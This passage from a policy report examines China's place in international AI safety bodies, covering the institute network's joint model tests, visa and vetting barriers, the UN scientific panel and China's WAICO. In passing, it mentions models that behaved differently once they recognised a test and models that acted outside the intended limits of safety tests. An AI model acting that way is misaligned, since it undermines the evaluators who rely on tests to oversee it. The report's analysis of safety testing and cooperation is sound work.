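The NeurIPS data partly fit this prediction, since established researchers have stayed in the United States and a smaller share of younger ones seems to come. Flynn and colleagues also found that after 2016, the share of references in Chinese papers that pointed to American work fell by 4 to 7 percent compared with references to British work, and by 10 to 12 percent for recent American papers. Anyone could still read most of those papers, so access alone probably does not explain the fall. Scientists may hear about new work through colleagues and meetings, and use less of it when those contacts weaken. But citations also reflect politics and fashion, so this is indirect evidence at best.

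There is also evidence that China can build up this knowledge without sending people abroad. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study of DeepSeek researchers, which found that China now produces people able to work on leading models who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Chinese companies also release many of their models openly, and American start-ups build on them. Engineers can learn a lot by running and examining these models, even if they never meet the people who made them.

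The claim is more convincing for AI safety than for AI in general, though nobody has measured it there. A published safety test includes the questions and scores, but may leave out how testers noticed that a model was behaving differently because it recognised the test, or which methods they abandoned. The Quincy Institute argues that when collaboration stops, research can also move into more closed settings where outsiders see less of it. Easing visa restrictions would solve only part of the problem, because companies in both countries also keep much of this information from domestic rivals.

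## The network of government AI safety institutes

Government testers also have practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which software settings distort a score. Nine countries and the European Union exchange some of this knowledge through an international network of AI safety institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and the membership has not changed since the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

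The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Before the San Francisco meeting, the members agreed to work together on safety research, testing methods, the interpretation of results and information sharing. The American institute became the network's first chair, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

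In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS and dropped "AI safety" from the group's name. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its stated purpose is to find reliable ways to measure what advanced AI can do. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document. The document covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable and find the limits of a model's abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

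### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions) covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in fourteen languages. The model's mathematics scores initially differed between institutes by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared code and output logs and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. Experts met weekly during the work, and network members discussed the language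 results at a virtual roundtable.

Singapore led a second test in early 2025, which examined whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran the prompts in every language and sent the answers to the other institutes with a marking guide. Each institute's speakers then judged the answers in one to three languages. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages, including Mandarin, than in English.

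The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. An agent could fail by doing something harmful or by refusing a harmless request. The better of the two agents tested passed about 57 percent of tasks in its best language, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Britain led separate cybersecurity tests with Australia and the EU, and other members helped read the transcripts.

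Both 2025 tests included Mandarin, although no Chinese institute took part. In the second test, Australia also ran the Mandarin prompts independently. The United States, though a member of the network, does not appear among the participants in either test. The institutes relied mostly on public test questions and could divide the work by exchanging files, without travelling.

### How members join

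The network began without a secretariat or formal rules on who could join and how members would make decisions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies, not an organisation in its own right. The members have not announced a procedure for admitting a new country.

There is no public record that the network has invited China to join or that China has applied. Two months before the San Francisco meeting, Raimondo said officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. They did not represent China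 as an observer. If they attended in person, US visa rules did not keep all Chinese experts out.

The reason for China's absence is unclear. DigiChina mentions three possibilities: Chinese bureaucracy moved slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. China had no national institute at the November 2024 launch, which probably explains part of its absence then. This explanation became much weaker when China created one three months later.

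### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Tsinghua University, a member, describes it as a coalition of eight existing institutions. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it used an address and phone number at Tsinghua. The UK institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has said that CnAISDA has government support, but its exact relationship with the government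 is unclear.

Several of CnAISDA's members do test AI models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an analysis of severe risks from Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same three researchers. The network had used Inspect in its first joint test, so at least one Chinese laboratory already works with a tool that foreign institutes have used.

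Most documented contact with network members has involved individual Chinese institutions. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The UK institute has approached Chinese organisations. CnAISDA itself hosted panels with foreign experts in Shanghai in July 2025. There is no public record of a joint test between CnAISDA and a network member.

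American institutes have had an extra reason for caution since March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on the Entity List. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers, it will probably discourage such contact because the legal boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI.

### Who can work at the institutes

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The US government generally reserves permanent civil service jobs for American citizens, so a Chinese citizen's more realistic route into NIST is as a research associate, an outside researcher who works in its laboratories under an access agreement.

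Early in 2026 NIST moved to restrict that route. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported the planned three-year limit in February, and managers told researchers about it only verbally. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* cited sources who said NIST would first review people from six "high-risk" countries, including China. Some international researchers' agreements were shortened to end on 31 March. A three-year cap would have been a serious problem for doctoral students, whose projects at NIST take five to seven years.

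NIST said the changes were meant to reduce risk to the country and support its mission. Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, argued at a congressional hearing that the United States was "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then returned to China. That argument is weaker for established AI researchers of Chinese origin, because most of them have stayed in the United States.

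Democrats on the House Science Committee objected in a letter on 20 February. On 6 March NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told staff by email that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no fixed time limit. But Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had not restored the agreements it had already shortened, and Burkhardt said a review of the security rules was continuing. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. It is unclear whether any of those affected worked at CAISI.

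The UK AI Security Institute is more open. UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says the institute can hire people of "almost all nationalities" for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but does not name the exceptions. Applicants for non-technical jobs must meet civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence).

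Security vetting excludes more people, though not every post requires it. The institute says applicants usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain for the two lower levels of clearance and ten for the highest. An advertisement for a post requiring the middle level, known as SC, said applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years (UK AISI). Applicants who meet the residence requirement can still be refused clearance.

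| Post | Could a Chinese citizen hold it? |
|---|---|
| Permanent federal job at CAISI | Generally no |
| NIST research associate | Possibly, subject to a security review and a suitable visa |
| UK technical job without vetting | Probably, with a sponsored visa |
| UK technical job with SC clearance | Usually only after several years in Britain |
| UK non-technical job | Only if they meet civil service rules, for example through permanent residence |
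| Secondment from a Chinese institution | No known arrangement |

A Chinese doctoral graduate of a British university could therefore apply for some jobs at the UK institute, while an engineer arriving directly from Beijing would have fewer options. Proclamation 10043 could also apply to a researcher going to NIST on a J-1 exchange visa. A CAICT employee would probably also need permission from their employer in China.

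### How much visas add

Visa restrictions currently play little part in China's absence from the network. Chinese institutes are not members, so they cannot send member representatives even if those people have visas. Citizenship and vetting rules also bar Chinese citizens from many of the sensitive jobs. No public report describes a Chinese expert missing a network meeting or joint test because of visa problems.

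If the members admitted China, visas would matter more, especially for meetings. The network met in the United States in November 2024 and December 2025. CnAISDA's listed experts include professors and heads of research institutions. Any who are Communist Party members and travel on ordinary visitor visas would need a new visa for each American meeting. However, the network has held several meetings alongside large machine-learning conferences. The dates of these conferences are public long in advance, so Chinese experts would have more time to obtain visas and exit approval.

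Visa rules would probably interfere less with joint tests. A Chinese institute could have worked from Beijing in either 2025 test, translating prompts or marking Mandarin answers, if Chinese officials had allowed it to exchange the files. More sensitive tests may require staff to meet in person, but a visa would not give a Chinese tester access to them if the network followed the advice of Adan and colleagues. They advised against sharing access to unreleased models across the network, even among existing members, and suggested that methods for testing national security risks might be best kept to institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

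The evidence therefore suggests that membership and security rules are the main barriers. If members ever offered long secondments to Chinese staff, visa problems could still disrupt them, but governments would first have to agree to share sensitive work.

### Whether to admit China

The best argument for admitting China to the network is that it builds some of the most capable AI models and dangerous failures can cross borders. Li and Li (2024) argued in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, that China's role in developing AI entitled it to help set global norms. Raimondo said every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism. In 2026, models from American companies and China's Moonshot AI acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.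 Testers in both countries could learn from comparing such incidents, though they could do so outside the network.

Comparing methods also helps testers learn whether a difference in results comes from the model or the test. In the first joint test, three friendly institutes got noticeably different mathematics scores from the same model until they examined one another's code. Chinese and American testers could disagree in the same way about whether a model can help make a weapon, and neither side would know why unless they compared methods.

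Opponents worry that cooperation would help China build stronger AI. A technique that reveals a model's hidden abilities for a safety test may also help a developer improve the model. Companies might share less with an institute if they expected a Chinese competitor to see its results. CnAISDA's membership adds to the concern, since Singer and colleagues report that one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also works in the military industry, where it says it provides testing services. The network's members might also ask what CnAISDA would contribute, since it appeared to have no testing staff of its own.

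These objections are strong for secret models and weapons-related tests, but much weaker for the network's published work. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and the benchmarks from the first test, and Chinese researchers can read the results. Network members already make this distinction. In 2026 the Canadian institute called for being as open as possible about test methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

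The network could include China without making it a full member. Adan and colleagues proposed that China could join as a non-voting associate, or that individual Chinese institutions could join short projects as observers. Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to only some sessions of its 2023 AI summit. A small project on public benchmarks would be a sensible trial, because members could end it if it went badly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an easier partner than BAAI, because it already uses the UK institute's software and BAAI is on the US Entity List.

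## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

China is outside the network of government institutes, but people from Chinese institutions work on both main international projects that summarise AI research for governments. The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and two of its 40 members are Chinese. The International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, has had writers and advisers from Chinese institutions. No public account describes any of them missing a meeting because of problems getting a visa or exit approval.

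### How the UN chose its experts

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025 and asked it for a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses. Anyone could apply that autumn, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* explains that the UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency (ITU) and its education and science agency (UNESCO) reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people from 37 countries. No nationality may have more than two members, and China, the United States and Germany each have two.

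The Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Song directs the School of Artificial Intelligence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business and now runs ZJ Lab, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and do not speak for their governments.

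Guterres's list went to the General Assembly in February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

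According to AP, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

The argument about authority is weak, because the panel cannot set rules or even recommend policies. The complaint about transparency is more reasonable. The UN's published criteria cover expertise, discipline, gender and region, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees, but its FAQ does not explain how reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40. Ukraine's objection was narrower. It said the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

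Companies may also influence the panel. Oweke (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Neither Chinese member now works mainly for a private AI developer, so the panel has nobody with current inside knowledge of a company like DeepSeek. China's exit controls are probably not the reason, because applications closed in October 2025, about seven months before the first reports that AI staff at private firms needed approval to travel. However, DeepSeek's employees had apparently begun handing in their passports by that October.

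### More than 60 online meetings and one in Madrid

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. It then divided into seven working groups on subjects such as AI science, the economy, security and human rights. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and join their meetings. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that most members had two or three online meetings a week, including a weekly session of the whole panel, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript.

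Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat handles logistics and helps with drafting, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that its members held over 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person before publishing their preliminary report in July.

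| Event in 2026 | Format | What is known about attendance |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting, 3 March | Online | Members elected the co-chairs |
| Madrid meeting, from 22 April | In person | No public attendance list found; Guterres joined by video |
| General Assembly briefing, New York, 19 June | In person | Both co-chairs attended |
| Report launch, New York, 1 July | Hybrid | Both co-chairs joined remotely |
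| Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | In person, with a livestream | The panel presented its findings |

The first meeting was virtual, according to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, although press photographs of Guterres in New York could suggest that the members gathered there. At the July launch, Bengio was in Canada and Ressa spoke from Amsterdam airport, according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Neither mentioned a visa problem, and both had been in New York twelve days earlier.

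Spain hosted the April meeting in the lower house of its parliament, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published a group photograph from Madrid but no list of names, so we cannot confirm that both Chinese members were there. To attend, they would have needed Spanish visas and, if their posts required it, exit approval, and nobody has reported a refusal of either.

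Song and Wang also both "shared insights" at a meeting at UN headquarters in New York on 5 May, according to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026). CAST's account does not rule out a video link, but if they spoke in person, both had American permission to enter and had been free to leave China less than two weeks after the Madrid meeting. This was a separate meeting about helping other countries build AI skills, and the Chinese and Zambian ambassadors co-chaired it. CAST described the two scientists as its consultants to the UN and reported that they presented Chinese practices. That is compatible with serving on the panel in a personal capacity, but it may not reassure critics who worry about government influence.

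### What the members gained by meeting

The Madrid meeting came less than three months before the report was due. Bengio told the General Assembly that members had used it to settle the report's structure and scope. They also created a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions and keep the drafts consistent.

In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member strongly disagreed with a conclusion. They agreed that everyone would see the whole text before publication and could have a disagreement recorded at the end, but that nobody could veto what most members supported. No one ended up recording a disagreement.

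Bengio called the meeting "an unequivocal success" and asked governments to pay for more. As a chair seeking funding, he had a reason to praise it, but the meeting did produce concrete results. A member who missed Madrid would have had less influence on how the panel works for the rest of its term, while missing one of 60 online meetings would have mattered little. In-person meetings are therefore probably most valuable early on, when members barely know one another and have not yet agreed on procedures.

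The panel also needs fewer formal sessions than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments must approve. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explained that richer countries opposed giving governments any channel to influence the AI panel. The AI panel therefore does not have to wait for American and Chinese delegates to meet and agree on its wording, which a visa dispute could delay.

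### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

The members wrote the report in about a month and a half. They concluded that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also described a concentrated industry, in which the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

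Ressa told reporters that agreement between nationalities had been easier than expected. But to agree this widely, the members had to limit themselves to statements that nearly all of them could accept. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the two-day meeting in Geneva. More than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants attended, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, but governments are meant to use it to discuss how to respond to the panel's evidence.

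The next Dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the July *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is due to produce its first full annual report for that meeting. Song and Wang will need US permission to present it in person. If their employers work at the same pace as Beijing Normal University, they would need invitation letters by about February.

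### The host country's duty

The United States hosts the UN under a 1947 treaty, the Headquarters Agreement. Section 11 forbids American authorities to impose "any impediments" on travel to or from the headquarters district by these groups:

- representatives of member states and UN officials
- experts performing missions for the UN
- accredited journalists
- representatives of recognised non-governmental organisations
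- other people whom the UN invites on official business.

The duty applies even if the United States is on bad terms with the traveller's government. If these people need visas, section 13 requires the United States to issue them free of charge and "as promptly as possible".

The treaty therefore covers independent experts as well as diplomats. The panel's preliminary report confirms that its members are UN "experts on mission", so the United States must let Song and Wang enter for panel business at headquarters. An outside specialist whom the UN invites to advise the panel there could qualify under the last category. The treaty gives these visitors much stronger protection than a university's guest has.

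The protection covers only the headquarters district and the journey to it. The United States still controls entry to the rest of the country, so officials could admit Wang for a UN meeting but refuse a visit to a laboratory in California. The treaty also does not apply to meetings in Madrid or Geneva, where travellers depend on Spanish or Swiss entry rules and on those countries' arrangements with the UN.

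When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it added a statement preserving the United States' right to safeguard its security. American governments have cited security to refuse some visitors, but the UN's lawyers have rejected the idea that security overrides the duty to admit people on UN business. The agreement provides for arbitration, but that would take far longer than a typical UN meeting.

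In November 1988 the United States denied a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva the following month so that he could speak. In 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other Palestinian officials before the Assembly's September meetings. The Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

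The case of Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on human rights in the Palestinian territories, is closer to the panel's situation. The United States imposed sanctions on her in July 2025 over her UN work, and in October she presented a report to a General Assembly committee by video from South Africa. All three disputes concerned the Palestinians, a subject on which the United States was prepared to defy most other governments. They show that the treaty cannot guarantee entry when a refusal matters enough to Washington. That does not mean the United States would treat a Chinese AI scientist the same way, and it has shown no sign of doing so.

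An expert's own government can also prevent a trip. In the 1980s a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania did not let him travel to Geneva to present it, though the UN did receive the report in writing. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that experts on UN missions have legal protections even against their own state, unless that state has validly opted out. These protections come from a separate UN convention, which China has joined without accepting its clause on taking disputes to the Court. The UN could therefore object if China refused to let Song or Wang leave for panel business, but it would have little power to make China reverse the decision.

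### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. It is narrower than the UN panel's report and covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how to reduce them.

Chinese institutions took part in the January 2025 edition at three levels:

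- **Writing:** Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing was one of the writers.
- **Senior advice:** Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were among the senior advisers.
- **National representation:** Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel as China's representative.

About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated people to that advisory panel. Some members are officials and others are researchers. Singapore's member works for the government's media and technology regulator, while Spain's runs a research institute, according to *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, a British government list. The panel's members comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report contains.

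As on most scientific panels, a Chinese contributor can do nearly all this work from Beijing. A professor who sends written comments on a chapter needs neither a visa nor approval to leave China.

Contributors to the Safety Report have no right of entry under the Headquarters Agreement unless they are also on UN business. Those attending a drafting meeting in the United States would face the normal visa rules. This has mattered little because Bengio works in Montreal and Britain has provided much of the administrative support.

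The two projects also share people and evidence. At least five members of the UN panel worked on the January 2025 edition, including Bengio, and Gill represented the UN on its advisory panel. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the Safety Report's summary of AI risks. Advice from Tsinghua professors may therefore have reached the UN indirectly, without anyone travelling to New York.

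### Have travel rules affected the results?

There is no evidence that travel or visa restrictions have hindered the UN scientific panel or the International AI Safety Report. Both projects published their reports with contributors from China, and no public account names a Chinese participant whom a visa refusal or missing exit approval kept away. When numerous delegations questioned the UN panel's co-chairs at the June briefing, no one complained about visas, including China's representative, who warned against an AI "iron curtain".

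The UN report's weaknesses have other causes. It is preliminary because the members had less than five months between their appointment and the deadline, and Bengio said it was clear from the start that they could not cover everything. Evidence on jobs, the environment and the effects of regulation was also thin because new AI systems spread faster than researchers can study them. The report does include Chinese work. Fudan University's commentary notes that it discusses Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download.

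Funding has been a more visible obstacle to in-person meetings than visas. Bengio asked governments to fund further retreats but did not ask them to make it easier for members to travel. US political support has also weakened, which easier visas would not have prevented. The United States voted against the UN panel and, according to *Time* magazine, declined to back the second edition of the Safety Report, which China and other countries supported.

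Travel restrictions could still harm the reports in ways that are hard to detect. A Chinese engineer who expects trouble getting exit approval might never apply to join the UN panel, and the UN has not published a list of applicants that would show such gaps. Less contact between Chinese and American laboratories could also leave less joint research to summarise. Neither effect is documented, and both would take years to appear in a report. The UN panel has so far published only one.

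## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai, where representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Foreigners would therefore face most of the travel difficulties, whereas Chinese members of the UN panel may have to travel to New York, Madrid or Geneva.

### The agreement and its signatories

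Premier Li Qiang proposed the body on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, as TASS's *China proposes establishing global AI cooperation organization* reported.

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It will be outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

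Safety is only a small part of the planned work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. After the signing, the state broadcaster CCTV said in a report carried by Haikou Net (2026) that the first priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. These priorities do not include testing advanced models. In 2025, by contrast, the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China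 to Counter Western Dominance*.

CCTV also reported that membership would not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. That makes it easier for governments to join, but suggests WAICO will have little power to restrain a dangerous project. The agreement covers the body's organs and decision-making, but the official summaries do not name the organs or explain how members will vote. It is therefore unclear whether China could outvote or block the others.

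The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia were among them. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That makes 37, but by November China counted 38 founding members, so either one more government had signed or the original 29 did not include China.

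The United States, Canada and Australia were not among the first signatories, and there is no report that Britain or any EU country has signed since. WAICO therefore includes China but not the United States, the other leading country in AI.

### Not yet in operation

By signing a treaty like WAICO's, a government usually shows only that it intends to join. It becomes bound when it ratifies or accepts the agreement, and such a treaty normally takes effect once a set number of signatories have done so. Some reports nevertheless treat the signing as WAICO's founding. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), for example, describes the organization as "formally established" that day.

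China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a briefing that China was the first country to do so, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru (2026).

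The agreement is probably not in force. Only two of its 38 signatories are known to have accepted it, and no government has announced that it has taken effect. The official summaries do not give the number of ratifications needed. In November Guo still described WAICO as in preparation. By 5 December no one had publicly announced a head, budget or staff for it, or reported any safety work.

### Whose travel gets easier

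Chinese experts can attend a meeting in Shanghai without an entry visa or exit approval. An engineer at DeepSeek whom officials would not let fly to San Francisco could take a train to WAICO's offices. Meetings there could give foreign testers access to the company specialists who are hardest to meet abroad. The engineer would still need DeepSeek's consent to discuss an unreleased model and have to follow Chinese secrecy and export rules.

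How difficult it is for foreigners to enter China depends on their nationality and length of stay. Citizens of France, Germany, Italy and many other European countries can visit for up to 30 days without a visa, for purposes that include business and exchanges. In late 2025 the government extended this temporary policy to the end of 2026. It does not cover Americans, but they can spend up to ten days in Shanghai without a visa if they are travelling on to a third country.

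| Participant | Permission needed for a WAICO meeting in Shanghai |
|---|---|
| Chinese AI engineer living in China | No entry visa or exit approval; perhaps the employer's consent |
| German professor, three-day visit | No visa under the temporary scheme |
| American professor, three-day visit | A visa, unless travelling on to a third country |
| Foreign employee, three-year post | Chinese permission to live and work there, probably under special rules for WAICO staff |
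| Chinese employee sent to a meeting in Brazil | Possibly exit approval, and a visa if Brazil requires one |

The last row matters because an international secretariat has to send people abroad. A Chinese expert working for WAICO would face the usual restrictions when travelling to one of its workshops outside China.

China easily attracts foreign experts for a few days. The conference that opened the day after the signing had 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). But for an American scientist, speaking at a large public event is a much smaller commitment than moving to Shanghai with a family, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the organization can recruit permanent staff.

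### Immunity and recruitment

Besides entry to the country, foreign staff of an international organisation usually need the host to promise them legal immunity for official acts. This immunity prevents local courts from trying an employee over, for example, a report that criticises one of the host's companies. Governments normally make these promises in the founding treaty, a separate host agreement or both.

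The official summaries of WAICO's agreement do not cover entry, residence or immunity, and China has not announced a host agreement. The legislature's one-sentence decision to ratify, published by Beijing Daily (2026), contains no reservation, so if the agreement does protect staff, China has not opted out of that protection. The summaries also do not cover how WAICO will recruit, including whether it may hire citizens of countries that have not joined. If it may not, American and British experts would be ineligible whatever China's visa rules.

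China has already accepted legal protections for the staff of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank headquartered in Beijing. The bank's founding articles give employees immunity for official acts and exempt foreign staff from many immigration restrictions. The bank has more than 100 approved members, including Britain, France and Germany, and it has hired people from the United States, which is not a member. A treaty body in China can therefore recruit in the West if its rules allow it.

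Western candidates for WAICO may also remember a public dispute at the AIIB. Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's communications, resigned in June 2023, left China and alleged that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, and its internal review found no evidence for his claim, but Canada froze its dealings with the bank. Immunity would not have resolved this dispute over who really ran the bank.

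### Would foreign experts move there?

China has been trying to recruit scientists from abroad. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreigners who work in science and technology. Unlike an ordinary work visa, it does not require an employer or host in China to sponsor the applicant. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that the government had made recruiting leading scientists a national priority and was offering lucrative research grants, but was struggling to attract foreign AI researchers.

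These policies are only indirect evidence about WAICO. Its permanent staff would probably enter under rules for international officials, so the K visa would matter more for visiting researchers and people on short projects. Research grants generally support work at Chinese universities or institutes and would not pay a secretariat's salaries. The newspaper's 30-to-1 ratio is also weak evidence, since it does not count job offers that foreigners turned down. But if well-funded laboratories struggle to recruit, a new organisation with no record of technical work may find it even harder.

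WAICO may not need many Americans for its training programmes, which it could staff with engineers from Indonesia, Brazil or Kazakhstan. Xi has also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, which could help to produce future candidates. Finding staff to test the most advanced models would be harder, because much of the experience is in American companies and the American and British institutes. WAICO would struggle to build a strong testing team without hiring some of their people or spending years training its own.

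Several risks might put them off:

- **Chinese security law.** Since July 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase that could apply to test results on a Chinese model. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage.
- **Exit bans on foreigners.** The new technology clause does not cover foreigners, but older Chinese law lets authorities stop foreigners from leaving during criminal and some civil cases. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China after authorities stopped one of its bankers from leaving.
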